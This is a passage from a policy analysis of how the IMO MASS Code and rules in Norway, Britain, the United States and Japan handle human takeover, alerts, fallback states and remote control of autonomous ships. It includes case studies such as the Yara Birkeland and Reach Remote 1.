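The ship then changes from remote to autonomous navigation. Section II/8.6 requires the concept of operations to set out the criteria and procedures for each change of mode. For this ship, the criteria might be that it is five miles offshore, visibility exceeds two miles and an operator has confirmed the change. The concept of operations must also identify who or what performs and supervises each function, and from where. The supervisor can be software, so one program may supervise another.

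Good criteria tell an operator when to switch modes, but she also needs to know whether the switch has happened. The Manawanui's officers were wrong about whether it had. The Code requires operators to know which systems they can control and where control is being exercised from. Software should also show the status of its tasks and give "accurate, understandable and relevant feedback". A lever that did nothing in autopilot and gave no warning would be hard to reconcile with that. The operators in Christensen and colleagues' trials asked for a constant display of whether a person or software is steering, but the Code does not expressly require one.

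### Readiness on watch

Under section II/8.7, the people responsible for the ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" while the software steers. They should be able to do so "without risk to the outcome of the task", but every takeover carries some risk.

Read strictly, this rules out relying on an officer who is asleep in a cabin. It also casts doubt on an operator who is busy with another ship's problem. Yet other provisions clearly expect centres to handle several ships:

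- A centre with several ships needs a safe manning document for each one. It also needs a master plan for watchkeeping, approved by every flag state that issued one of those documents.
- A workstation may show alerts for several ships if it groups them by ship and lets the operator pass a ship's alerts to another workstation.
- If a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the flag state may need to review the assumptions behind its approval.

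None of these provisions limits the number of ships per operator. The best way to reconcile them with the readiness rule is to read "prepared" as meaning that the operator can stop all other work when the ship signals for a handover. The Code supports that reading by requiring that dedicated operators, including the master, be able to take control during an emergency alarm and keep it until the emergency is over. Spare staff are essential under this reading because, if one of these operators was supervising six ships, somebody else must look after the other five.

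The duty of readiness also raises the question of whether the Code allows real autonomy. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which is based on an advanced draft of the Code, Friedman (2026) argues that required human oversight seems to contradict the definition of autonomous systems as ones that work without human intervention. The contradiction is smaller than she suggests, because the definition covers systems that decide on actions without a person "under specified conditions", and somebody can stand ready without intervening. But she is right to doubt that the Code allows full autonomy, since a ship with nobody on call could not satisfy section II/8.7.

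### The alert and the takeover

An hour later, the ship is three miles from a fog bank and heading toward it at 12 knots. Its automated navigation system is approved only for visibility above two miles, so an operator has to take over before the ship reaches the fog. She has 15 minutes to do so if the software alerts her now.

Chapter II/13 lists situations that should trigger an alert. One is when a critical system "exceeds or is about to exceed" its design domain, which is the closest the Code comes to describing a takeover request. An alert three miles from the fog fits this wording, but so does one at the edge of the fog, which leaves the person taking over no time.

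The rules on the form of alerts are more helpful. Where practicable, each situation should produce only one alert, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and decide what to do. The sound should direct the operator to the screen that shows the cause. Only the workstation of the operator in charge should be able to silence the alert, though other workstations may display it. Equipment failures that affect the ship's automated functions should also trigger alerts. The one-second chirp in the Royal Majesty's chart room would fall well short of these rules.

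Section II/8.7 calls for the operator to have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and exercise control. Section II/10.7 adds that software should let the operator take over within a time frame that minimises risk and disruption. For the navigation system, section III/16.5 requires an override that is simple to use, independent of the system it controls and able to transfer control "immediately".

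A ship can have an override that works "immediately" and still not give its operator "ample" time, because how much time is ample depends on what the person needs. An operator who presses the override as soon as the alert sounds may have control of the rudder within a second or two and still not know that there are fishing boats in the fog. An inspector can easily test the override by pressing the button and watching the rudder. To test whether the time is ample, the flag state needs experiments with operators who were doing something else when the alert came.

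The Code does not state what a ship should do if nobody answers a navigation alert. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second alarm should sound at the control stations and throughout the ship. For other alerts, the Code relies on the basic principles of IMO's standard for bridge alerts. The owner can provide for an unanswered alert by making the operator's response a condition of the operational envelope. If the operator did not answer, the ship would then be outside its envelope and would have to enter a fallback state.

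### Moving control between centres

The operator brings the ship through the fog. That evening the owner moves control to a second centre, where a night shift is starting. Section III/18.2.5 requires the following:

- The centres and the ship can transfer and synchronise all the necessary information.
- Only one location can exercise control at a time.
- Displays in the centre and on board clearly indicate which location that is.
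- The ship does not lose control during the transfer.

The transfer should also work during a failure or emergency at a centre, when the outgoing operator may be unable to brief anyone.

These rules do more to keep the ship steered than to ensure that the incoming operator understands the situation. Another provision gives her enough time to establish situational awareness before she takes responsibility for a watch. But the Code does not require her to state that she has accepted control, require the outgoing operator to stay until she is ready, or postpone the transfer when the ship is manoeuvring to avoid a hazard. The STCW standard for relieving an officer of the watch has rules on all three. A flag state can apply that standard to a shore centre, and has good reason to.

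On a ship with a working bridge, an officer on board could take control from the centre, because the Code defines override as taking over functions that are under autonomous or remote operation. If the centre also has an override, it could take control back. The rule that only one location can have control prevents both from steering at once, but it does not determine which should prevail. The Code leaves this to the "clear lines of authority" that the owner must establish between people on board and ashore.

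### Losing the link

Chapter III/17 requires the communication link to the ship to keep its full capacity after any single failure. If capacity falls for other reasons, the most important data should get through first. The owner must monitor the link and have measures ready for poor performance or disconnection, including entering a fallback state when necessary. The Code sets no maximum delay or minimum bandwidth. Instead, the centre's certificate records the performance the flag state has accepted.

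A fault does not always put the ship into a fallback state. The Code distinguishes several conditions, which might look like this on the example ship:

| Condition | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The ship is within its operational envelope | Software steers in clear weather |
| Degraded state | A system is outside its own limits, but the ship is still within its envelope | Fog blinds the cameras and an operator steers by radar |
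| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its envelope | The link fails and the ship slows down and holds its position |
| Contingency plan | The ship goes beyond a predefined fallback state | The ship drifts towards the coast and the owner sends a tug |

The takeover in the fog kept the ship within its envelope. Once the link fails, the ship depends on a response its designers chose in advance.

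Section II/8.4 requires the fallback response to avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment, and the fallback state not to create an intolerable risk. It does not list acceptable states. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state, because a ship that can safely stop in open water may block a narrow channel if it stops there. It may need to anchor instead, and the Code requires anchoring equipment that works remotely or autonomously in a fallback state.

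The ship should be able to notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but it can't if the link has failed completely. The operators will know only that they have lost contact, and will have to assume that the ship is doing what its designers intended. The master ashore remains responsible throughout and "should have the means to intervene when necessary", but can't intervene without a link. The Code does not resolve this. Spare links make a complete failure less likely, but only a person on board could remove the dependence on a link.

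### The master and a reduced crew

The Code settles several questions about command that earlier IMO discussions had left open or made conditional:

- Every ship has a human master, whatever its mode of operation, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times.
- Only one master is responsible for a ship at a time, though several may take turns during a voyage.
- The master may be on board or at a remote operations centre.
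- If there are crew or other persons on board, the master should be on board too.

The last rule deals with a case that worried delegates in 2024, in which a ship has a crew aboard and a master ashore, and the link between them fails. The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* (2026) singles out the rule as one of the few matters of specific interest in the Code. It greatly affects owners who want smaller crews. If an owner moves the navigational watch ashore but keeps two engineers aboard to look after the machinery, the master must sail with them, so the crew is at least three.

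This may be the safest arrangement for handovers that the Code allows. When an alert sounds at night, an officer awake ashore can take over at once while the master sleeps. If the link fails, the master can go to the bridge and steer. He will need several minutes to get there and understand the traffic, so the ship still needs a fallback state, but it does not have to stay in that state until the link returns. The owner must make sure that an alarm on board wakes the master, and that he and the officer ashore know which of them has control.

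The rule also means that owners save much more by removing the last of the crew than by making earlier cuts. Removing one of the engineers saves one person's wages, but removing both lets the master go ashore as well and saves the cost of living quarters. Some owners may therefore prefer an uncrewed ship even where a small crew would be safer. A flag state can refuse to approve the uncrewed ship, but the cost of keeping a crew will influence the discussion.

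Read literally, the rule would also require a master on board whenever a pilot boards an otherwise empty ship or the ship picks up a survivor from the water. The drafters can hardly have meant this, because in the chapter on rescue they expect survivors to communicate with a centre ashore. A mandatory version of the Code should limit the rule to people who sail with the ship.

The Code does not state whether one person may be master of several ships at once. Such an arrangement would be hard to justify, because the Code requires the master to be able to take control in an emergency, and two ships could have emergencies at the same time.

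### A shore centre as part of the bridge

STCW requires a watch officer to be on the bridge or in a directly associated location. Section II/14.1.3 of the Code allows flag states to consider a remote operations centre "a directly associated location to the navigational bridge", or part of the machinery space, so that STCW's watchkeeping provisions may also apply to remote operators. An officer at a console ashore would then meet STCW's location rule.

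One delegation objected, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). It argued that the Code should not change mandatory requirements such as those on bridge watchkeeping, though it acknowledged that interpretations may vary. It also thought there was too little experience of shore centres' performance to decide whether one could count as directly associated with the bridge. The committee referred the matter to its working group, which reaffirmed the text.

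The delegation had the better legal argument, because STCW's wording suggests rooms beside the bridge and the Code cannot change that wording. Later practice can help interpret a treaty if it shows that the parties agree on its meaning, but a provision that only lets each flag state choose is weak evidence of agreement. A port state that reads STCW literally could still object to the empty bridge.

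The provision is still useful. An IMO working group concluded in 2023 that STCW does not cover people ashore. If that is right, flag states without the provision would have to write their own watchkeeping rules for shore centres. The Code gives them a basis for using the existing rules, including those on relieving the watch. It also requires remote operators to be qualified to at least the STCW standard, whether or not the flag state treats their centre as part of the bridge.

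Another provision lets a flag state count experience in a shore centre as sea service when an officer renews a certificate. An operator could therefore stay certified for decades without going back to sea, and lose the feel for a ship that suited her to the job. The Code requires training and drills for emergencies, which may help, but does not specify how often operators should practise a takeover.

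### Why the Code sets no time limit

The Code refers to time in nearly every provision on handovers but never gives a figure:

| Provision | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| II/8.7.4 | A person gaining awareness and assuming control | "Ample time" |
| II/10.7 | Software letting a person take over | A time frame that "minimizes risk and disruption" |
| II/14.2 | A new master or watch officer at a centre | "Sufficient time" |
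| III/16.5 | The override of the navigation system | "Immediately" |

By contrast, the UN regulation on automated lane keeping sets a normal minimum of 10 seconds.

There is a good case for not setting a minimum takeover time. The Code uses goal-based rules, which set an aim and leave the designer to show how the ship will achieve it. A single minimum could not suit both an operator at her console and a master asleep in his cabin, or both a river and an ocean. One minute would be too short for most situations at sea, and 20 minutes would rule out ships that can safely manage with less. Designers might also do no more than meet the legal minimum. Only a few small experiments have timed takeovers of ships, so any figure chosen in 2026 would have been largely a guess.

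However, this defence fits the structure of the Code badly. IMO's committee describes parts I and II as prescriptive and only part III as goal-based. Many requirements in part III, including the override, come with "expected performances", which state what a system must do to satisfy them. The "ample time" provision, which matters most for a takeover, is in part II and has neither a prescribed figure nor an expected performance, so it is among the hardest to check.

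Goal-based rules are also harder for flag states to apply. An official can check a test report against a fixed minimum, but judging whether the time allowed for a handover is ample takes expertise in human performance, software and navigation. During the committee's debate, delegates warned that many developing countries have limited technical expertise for overseeing automated ships. Flag states may also judge identical ships differently, which would let an owner register wherever the judgment is most convenient.

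The Code could avoid these problems without setting a single number for all ships. It could require the owner to declare the two times in SINTEF's criterion, the operator's maximum response time and the automation's deadline, for each mode of operation. The ship's record already has a table that lists who performs and supervises each function in each mode, so this would add only two columns. An inspector could then compare the two times and ask for the evidence behind them. An owner who cannot estimate them has no basis for promising that the operator will have ample time.

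A limit on ships per operator is harder to justify at present, because the safe number depends on the traffic, the displays and the backup staff. The workload evaluation is a better tool, as long as flag states ask what happens when two ships need the operator at the same time.

### The experience-building phase

IMO deferred Saudi Arabia's proposal to include human-automation interaction in the Code. The group that met between committee sessions in autumn 2025 thought it more appropriate to consider the matter during an experience-building phase, in which governments and industry will report how the Code works in practice. The committee agreed and added the proposal to the documents for that phase.

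The Code covers oversight, alerts and software that people can control, but its treatment of design is thin. A draft submission to IMO held by the Council of the European Union records an agreement to move the provisions on human-centred design and human-machine interaction into the chapter on system design. In the adopted text, that chapter's section on human-centred design is a single sentence. The Cook Islands told the committee that the draft had not given the human element enough consideration.

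Shipping Australia, an industry association, wants the phase to test shared responsibility, joint decision-making, emergency response and "operational handover in practice", and it stresses the quality of the data. Useful reports would give the time of each takeover request, when somebody accepted control, the first action and how much time remained. They would have to include late and failed takeovers, which owners have the least reason to publicise. The Code already requires ships to log enough detail to reconstruct remote operations and automated decisions, but it requires them to keep the logs for only 30 days. Much of the evidence could disappear unless owners report promptly or keep their logs longer.

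Even good reporting will reveal little about rare failures. Suppose ten ships each spend 5,000 hours a year at sea and need a takeover every ten hours. That makes 5,000 takeovers a year, enough to show how long people usually take. If none failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,700, by the usual statistical rule for events that have not yet occurred. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 such ships would have about 300 failed takeovers a year. The remaining evidence on rare failures will have to come from experiments that deliberately create difficult takeovers.

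IMO expects work on a mandatory Code to begin in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). A new chapter of SOLAS would make the Code binding. Several delegations called the 2030 and 2032 dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group accepted that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, though it may revisit that date.

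The doubts are reasonable, because a delay has already shortened the experience-building phase. In 2024 IMO planned to adopt the non-mandatory Code at the committee's 110th session, with a mandatory one in force in 2032 at the earliest. It adopted the non-mandatory Code one session later but kept the 2032 date. At that 111th session, the working group also ran out of time to discuss a framework for the phase.

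That task has passed to the 112th session, which runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so it had produced no result by early December. The committee has agreed in principle to set up a working group at the session to develop the framework, a reporting template and specifications for a shared data store. If the group succeeds, governments will have one to two years to collect evidence before drafting of the mandatory Code begins. They can keep collecting it during drafting, but a template that omits takeover times would waste the part of the phase most likely to influence the first draft.

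## How Norway, Britain and the United States approve ships without crews

Before IMO adopted the MASS Code, national authorities were already deciding whether ships could operate without crews aboard. Many of the vessels involved fall outside the Code because they are too small or stay in domestic waters. Norway requires each owner to prove that a ship will be as safe without a crew as with one. Britain has written rules for small, remotely steered vessels. The United States applies laws written for crewed ships and lets Coast Guard officers judge the risk. None of the three countries specifies how quickly a person must be able to take over.

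### Norway's test of equal safety

The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Guidance in connection with the construction or installation of automated functionality* (2020) explains how Norway assesses ships that will be autonomous or remotely operated on domestic voyages. Norway had no special regulations for such ships, so the owner starts from the rules for a conventional ship of the same type, identifies those the design cannot meet, and shows that an alternative is at least as safe. If the owner removes an officer, something else must perform all of that officer's safety functions.

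The process has five main steps:

1. The owner writes a concept of operations. For each operation, it states what people do, what runs without them and when a person has to step in. It also covers the route, the expected traffic and when anyone will board.
2. The owner reviews the whole operation for hazards, and the authority generally wants to observe.
3. The authority makes a preliminary assessment. The shipyard should give notice of construction only if this shows that the project could work.
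4. The owner analyses the final design, including the consequences of each failure. If the project is especially new, complex or risky, an independent body has to verify the result.
5. The owner tests models, and then the ship itself in an approved area. Simulations may replace full-scale tests of individual systems but not of the whole ship.

The circular calls a fallback state a "minimum risk condition". A ship needs at least two in normal operation, and one must still be available after a fire, a flooded compartment, a blackout or a loss of contact with a control station. Anchoring, holding position or taking a crew on board can count. During trials, the owner must verify that the ship can reach a fallback state in every failure scenario. The circular is firmer than the MASS Code, under which the number of fallback states depends on the risk assessment.

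The authority must also accept the equipment and layout of the control centre and approve the competence of its operators. The owner must describe which functions the centre covers and how responsibility is divided between the centre and the ship.

This is a thorough way to find hazards, but it treats takeovers less strictly than fallback states. The owner must say when a person has to step in but doesn't have to say how long that person will need. The trials have to cover every part of the ship's operation, so an inspector could ask to see a takeover and time it. But the circular doesn't require a timed takeover, and an owner could presumably pass with an operator who knew exactly when the alarm would sound. The circular also sets no limit on the number of ships per operator.

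The circular may no longer be in force. The Norwegian original, the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *RSV 12-2020* (2020), appears to limit its validity to five years from the end of 2020. It is unclear whether the authority has renewed or replaced it.

### The Yara Birkeland

The Yara Birkeland is an electric ship that can hold 120 standard containers and carries cargo from a fertiliser plant in southern Norway to nearby ports. In 2017 its developers promised fully autonomous operation in 2020, according to Kongsberg's *Final design of Yara Birkeland revealed*. By 2021 Kongsberg was describing a two-year test period that would end with the ship being certified as autonomous. The ship entered commercial service with a crew in April 2022, and the owner planned to move the crew to a control centre ashore in 2023, according to the shipping association BIMCO (2022).

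The crew did not move ashore that year. Kongsberg reported in 2024 that the crew had shrunk from five to three, and would fall to two when the technician moved ashore. People were still on the bridge at all times, as the law required.

Massterly, a joint venture between Kongsberg and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, runs a remote operations centre for the Yara Birkeland and two electric barges, the Marit and the Therese, owned by the grocery retailer ASKO. The chief engineer's job was the first to move ashore. Kongsberg said the job already consists largely of monitoring automated systems, and that one person ashore could do it for all three vessels. It expected full approval in 2024, after tests overseen by DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority.

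Approval took longer and came in stages. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, in July 2025 the project got permission to run one vessel's engineering from shore, and in October it got permission to give each operator two vessels. In February 2026 it began a trial with three.

Adding one ship at a time is a sensible way to find out how many a person can supervise, because each stage produces evidence for the next. But the evidence concerns engineers, so it may not apply to navigators. STCW already allows engineers to be on call, and a machinery fault often leaves more time to respond than a ship crossing ahead.

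The trial also depended on the people still on board. Kenneth Vestly, the technician who worked the first shift with three ships, told Workboat365 that good tools help, but that talking with the crew is what makes the job work. The bridge team could presumably also check a machine for him. Success under these conditions is weak evidence that the centre could manage without the bridge team.

By about June 2026, three ships, evidently the same three, were sailing without a chief engineer on board, according to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*. The next goals were to move the navigator ashore and then the captain. The Marit still had two people on board who could take control, and was awaiting final approval to sail without them. In late May, the project's partners had demonstrated supervising several vessels in the Oslofjord, partly to persuade the authorities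 that it was realistic.

The Yara Birkeland's navigators and captains do not appear to have moved ashore by early December 2026, six years after its developers had expected the ship to be fully autonomous. Håvard Nordahl of SINTEF says that moving to uncrewed ships is difficult because the technology and regulations are immature.

### Reach Remote 1

Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel that inspects the seabed and underwater pipelines, already sails with nobody on board. It carries a robot that its operators control from shore. In 2022 BIMCO reported that Massterly would receive a remote-controlled offshore vessel in 2023, and that the vessel would never carry a crew. This was probably Reach Remote 1, which began work in April 2025.

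The Norwegian Maritime Authority approved it in stages:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The vessel starts work with a support vessel nearby, from which people can watch it |
| October 2025 | A trading permit lets it work without the support vessel |
| February 2026 | A Cargo Ship Trading Certificate replaces the temporary permission |

The certificate gives the vessel full Norwegian approval for commercial work in European waters, according to Reach Subsea's *Strategic inspection contract awarded with Reach Remote fully certified* (2026). Norway's standard is equal safety. The owner had to convince the authorities that its control was at least as good as on a crewed vessel, one of its vice-presidents told Fenstad (2026) in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord*.

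In Reach Subsea's *Reach Remote 1* (2025), the company's chief operating officer said its staff had proved that the vessel's safety and situational awareness were at least equal to those of crewed vessels, and that DNV and the authority had validated this. The authority was satisfied enough to grant the permit, but six months beside a support vessel cannot reveal much about rare failures. If the vessel spent 2,000 hours at sea in that time without a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 670 hours, or six a year for a vessel that works 4,000 hours a year. The authority therefore had to rely heavily on the design analysis and the fallback states.

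Reach Remote 1 probably reached this point before the Yara Birkeland because its operators have less to take over. Morten Ingebretsen of Kongsberg Maritime told SINTEF that these operators already have the overview that a fleet's operators get only when one of their ships has a problem. This suggests that they see the full picture all the time, as in a continuous remote watch. The vessel is also small and does much of its work offshore, whereas the Yara Birkeland goes in and out of harbours.

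Reach Subsea's two announcements do not list the conditions of the permit or the certificate, and they include no response time, minimum number of operators, or limits on weather or traffic. Such conditions may well exist, since the circular calls for owners to describe operational limits, but outsiders cannot compare them with those for other ships. The circular also requires vessels without a fixed area of operation to have updated documents before each operation at a new location. Reach Remote 1 could need frequent updates, because it is supposed to inspect much of a 3,500-kilometre pipeline network.

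The February certificate appears to be the latest step in the vessel's approval. Three contracts with the energy company Equinor were due to fill most of its time from April to September 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *Reach Subsea Secures Equinor Contracts for Uncrewed Vessel Operations* (2026). By May a sister vessel was also working without a crew, in Australian waters.

### Japan's MEGURI 2040 ships

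Japan has approved larger ships for automated navigation while they still carry crews. The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, funds MEGURI 2040, a project to bring autonomous ships into ordinary service. Three of the project's ships passed government inspection as autonomous vessels between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the Nippon Foundation (2026). They are the passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto, the container ship Genbu and the Hokuren Maru No. 2, a cargo ship that vehicles can drive onto.

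The Genbu is the most ambitious of the three. At 5,689 gross tonnage, it is slightly larger than the hypothetical cargo ship in the earlier sections. It serves Kobe, Osaka, Nagoya, Yokohama and Tokyo, according to Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026). The classification society ClassNK certified it on 26 January 2026, the transport ministry passed it two days later, and it entered regular service on 30 January (Nippon Foundation, 2026).

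The project describes its ships as equivalent to Level 4 on a scale for road vehicles, meaning that they can navigate without human intervention in designated waters or on designated routes. Experienced crew still stay on board the Olympia Dream Seto and can override the system in an emergency, according to Nippon Foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*. The two cargo ships probably carry crews as well.

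A centre on shore supports the ships. For the ferry's demonstration in December 2025, the project parked a mobile centre at the port of Shin-Okayama. The centre analyses the weather and monitors the ship's equipment for abnormalities, according to Nippon Foundation's *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan* (2026). By March 2026 the project had also tested shore support for several ships at once.

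Norway is moving the Yara Birkeland's crew ashore one job at a time, while Japan has let software navigate ships on commercial routes with a crew on board to correct it. The Japanese approach should produce more evidence about takeovers, because the crew can step in even if the link to shore fails. But the crew can also look out of the window, so the evidence will apply only partly to ships with no one on board.

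### Britain's rules for small uncrewed vessels

An annex to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *The Workboat Code Edition 3* (2023) sets out British rules for vessels that sail with nobody on board, which the Code calls remotely operated unmanned vessels (ROUVs). The Code has been in force since 13 December 2023. According to Stephenson Harwood's *MCA's new rules for remotely operated unmanned vessels come into force*, the rules were the first attempt by the agency, Britain's flag authority, to legislate for such vessels.

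The rules depend on size:

| Length | Route to approval |
|---|---|
| Under 2.5 metres | A general exemption |
| 2.5 to under 4.5 metres | A general exemption from certification, on set conditions |
| Under 24 metres in load-line length | A survey and a certificate under the Workboat Code |

Load-line length is measured near the waterline and is usually shorter than the full length of the hull. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 705 (M) Remotely operated unmanned vessels (ROUVs)* adds that the owner of a vessel between 2.5 and 4.5 metres may choose certification instead. Other countries do not have to accept the British exemptions in their waters.

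The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Workboat Code 3* also divides the sea into numbered areas, from category 6, the most restricted, to category 0, the open ocean. It requires higher qualifications for vessels that go further out. The most basic powerboat certificate, for example, is valid only for small open or inflatable boats in category 6. Remote operators need the same certificates as the crew of a comparable manned vessel, so an owner can't avoid these requirements by moving the job ashore.

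The annex covers only vessels with nobody on board. An owner who wants to remotely control a vessel with people on board has to use a different procedure, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MCA position on consultation feedback*.

### The British master and remote operators

The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703* (2024) explains who must be in the control centre and what they must be able to do. The centre may be on land, in a vehicle or on another vessel. The Code defines its control position as one that is manned while the vessel is underway. Read literally, this requires somebody to be at the controls for the whole voyage, not asleep or on call, which avoids much of the takeover problem.

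Each vessel has one master at a time. The master must be physically present in a remote operations centre and "readily available" to take control. If another operator is keeping the watch, the master must also be ready to help that operator. Masters may change with each shift or watch, which worried some IMO delegates in 2024, but each master must formally hand over command to the next.

Under the guidance, owners should also consider overlapping shifts, so that one operator can brief the next properly, and breaks with fresh air and natural light to prevent screen fatigue. The owner has to provide enough operators for emergencies as well as normal work, and should allocate tasks so that nobody has too much to do. The guidance sets no time limit for a "readily available" master to be at the controls, and it does not forbid one person from being master of several vessels.

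Besides their seagoing certificates, remote operators need training in remote operations, cyber security, the company's procedures and the particular vessel and centre. An annex lists topics for the remote operations training under twelve headings, and several address failures that have caused accidents on crewed ships. Operators practise changing steering modes and checking that the rudder and engines respond as ordered, which the Manawanui's officers needed to do. They learn to fix the vessel's position by a second method, which might have kept the Royal Majesty from running aground. They also learn how cameras and screens distort their judgement of distance.

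The annex includes demonstrations of handovers between operators, between masters, between control positions and between centres. For takeovers from software, operators must be able to explain their responsibility for intervening in automated navigation, but the annex lists no demonstration of an unexpected takeover. Owners need only consider the topics that apply to their vessels, and refresher training is recommended, with no fixed interval.

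The *RO Training Descriptor* describes a more formal scheme with three stages. Candidates first take a course and receive a certificate, then complete set tasks while keeping watch in a real centre, and later return for a more advanced course. The second stage could produce evidence about takeovers if the tasks include alarms that the trainee does not expect.

### When the British link fails

The owner's risk assessment must cover a loss of connectivity, according to Riviera's *Updated Workboat Code provides guidance on remotely operated vessels*. The vessel also needs a safe state, the British term for a fallback state.

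Under MGN 703, monitoring the link is one of the tasks that determine how many people the centre needs. Its training list covers noticing a weakening link, giving the most important data priority, switching to another communication system, putting the vessel into a safe state and recovering it afterwards. Operators also learn to monitor the vessel's position and the traffic around it while it is in that state. If every link has failed, they would need another source for this information, such as coastal radar or a nearby vessel.

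The guidance also requires the owner to have procedures for putting the vessel into a safe state if, in exceptional circumstances, the centre falls below its minimum staffing, until enough people are available again. This rule could apply when an operator collapses at the controls. The MASS Code, by contrast, does not specify what a ship should do when nobody answers a navigation alert. The British rule would be stronger if it also required the vessel to detect that nobody was responding, because a sole operator who has collapsed can't start the procedure.

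### The American work instruction

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (1 June 2026) gives local officers guidance on assessing uncrewed vessels. It replaced a policy on supervised testing. It creates no new legal duties and does not put the MASS Code into effect, though it describes the Code as a key step.

Who decides depends on whether the law requires the Coast Guard to inspect the vessel:

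| Type of vessel | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Uninspected, without paying passengers | A small survey drone | The Captain of the Port, who oversees safety in a port area |
| Uninspected passenger vessel | A small charter boat | Local officers must forward the request |
| Inspected | A cargo ship, tanker or tug | The local Officer in Charge, Marine Inspection, after a recommendation from headquarters |

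The instruction does not apply to government vessels outside commercial service. It also excludes drones of up to 35 feet (10.7 metres) that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal ocean and weather agency, uses for surveys or research. Congress defined this class of drones in a defence act for 2026.

No specific rules cover automation on uninspected vessels, so the owner of a survey drone does not apply for approval as an owner in Norway would. The owner should tell the Captain of the Port about the plans in advance, and the Captain can restrict the operation until someone has assessed the risks. The two may discuss the route, the sensors, the operators' training, how and when a person would intervene, and what happens if communications fail. The instruction lists a form of control with no human involvement, so it does not rule out full autonomy for these vessels.

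This system works only if owners come forward, because a Captain of the Port can't check the intervention plan for an unreported vessel. Marine Technology News' *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026) reported in July that the Coast Guard had found several uncrewed vessels operating in or near the approaches to major West Coast ports without prior coordination.

For inspected vessels, the local Coast Guard officer sends the proposal to headquarters with an initial recommendation. Headquarters replies with its own, and the local officer makes the final decision. The local officer and headquarters can authorise trials of remote and autonomous systems under human supervision. In its instruction, the Coast Guard encourages owners to record how long the system ran and which alarms occurred, so that it can later consider permanent approval. The instruction doesn't include the time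 between an alarm and the operator's response, which owners could log with little extra effort.

### Look-out, crew numbers and Congress

American law leaves the Coast Guard little room to approve a large cargo ship with nobody on board. Federal law sets a minimum number of licensed officers for certain inspected ships, and the instruction forbids local Coast Guard officers to approve fewer. Coast Guard headquarters may approve a smaller crew than its manual suggests, but only within the law.

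The instruction requires local officers to coordinate with headquarters on crewing plans that place watchkeepers somewhere other than control stations such as the bridge or engine room. A remote operations centre seems to fit this description, so the Coast Guard may be willing to consider one. But this requirement does not establish that a licensed officer ashore counts towards the legal minimum crew.

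To make cargo ships without crews clearly legal, Congress would have to amend section 8301 of title 46 of the US Code, which sets crew numbers. It could let the Coast Guard reduce the required number to zero for approved ships, or count licensed officers in an approved control centre towards that number. The second option would be safer, because it would keep qualified people responsible for the ship and let the law set conditions for the centre. Passenger vessels would need a further change, since even uninspected ones must have a licensed person in charge.

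The question of look-out was harder for Congress to settle because COLREG is a treaty. The instruction repeats COLREG's requirement for a proper look-out by sight and hearing at all times, and asks owners of uncrewed vessels to explain how they will comply. It does not specify whether cameras and microphones are enough. According to undated slides from the U.S. Coast Guard, it can exempt vessels from COLREG only on lights, shapes and sound signals. An owner therefore has to persuade the Captain of the Port that the sensors and the operator together amount to a look-out.

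According to the same slides, the Coast Guard has more freedom to reduce the engineering crew of an automated ship than the deck crew. Norway also moved the chief engineer ashore first. In both countries, the hardest jobs to move are those of the people who would have to take over navigation.

### Four questions for each country

The table compares the published rules. Individual certificates may contain stricter conditions.

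| Question | Norway | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the owner demonstrate a takeover? | Not by name, but trials must cover the whole operation and the fallback states | Training includes handovers between people and centres, but not an unexpected takeover from software | No; the owner may be asked to describe how a person would intervene |
| Is there a maximum response time? | No | No; the master must be "readily available" | No |
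| How many vessels may one person run? | No general limit; the engineering project moved from one to two and then three | No fixed limit; the owner must provide enough operators | No limit stated |
| Who is master? | The circular does not say | One person at a time, in a remote operations centre | The instruction does not say |

Britain's rules are the clearest about who is in command, although they are for small vessels. The Norwegian circular requires the owner to describe how the ship and the centre share responsibility, and the authority can decide who is master when it approves the ship. The gap in the American rules matters less for a small survey drone than for a cargo ship, which the law already requires to have licensed officers on board.

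All three countries could test response times without setting one figure for every vessel. Norwegian inspectors could trigger alarms without warning during the full-scale trials. British examiners could do the same in a training centre while the operator is busy with another task. The Coast Guard could add response times to the records it asks owners to keep. Such tests would show whether a particular operator on a particular vessel can act within the time the owner has assumed.

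The hypothetical cargo ship of 5,000 gross tonnage would face a different obstacle in each country. Norway could assess it under the circular's method for a domestic voyage, but a foreign voyage would also raise the treaty questions. In Britain, it would be far too large for the Workboat Code and would need another route to approval. In the United States, the law on crew numbers would probably prevent approval before anyone measured how long a takeover takes.

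## Who answers when a takeover at sea fails

A flag state's approval does not settle who pays when a takeover goes wrong. The MASS Code does not allocate liability either, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's briefing *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026). Claims therefore fall under older rules on collisions, cargo and defective products. No court appears to have applied those rules to a failed remote takeover yet, so the example has to be hypothetical.

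### An invented collision

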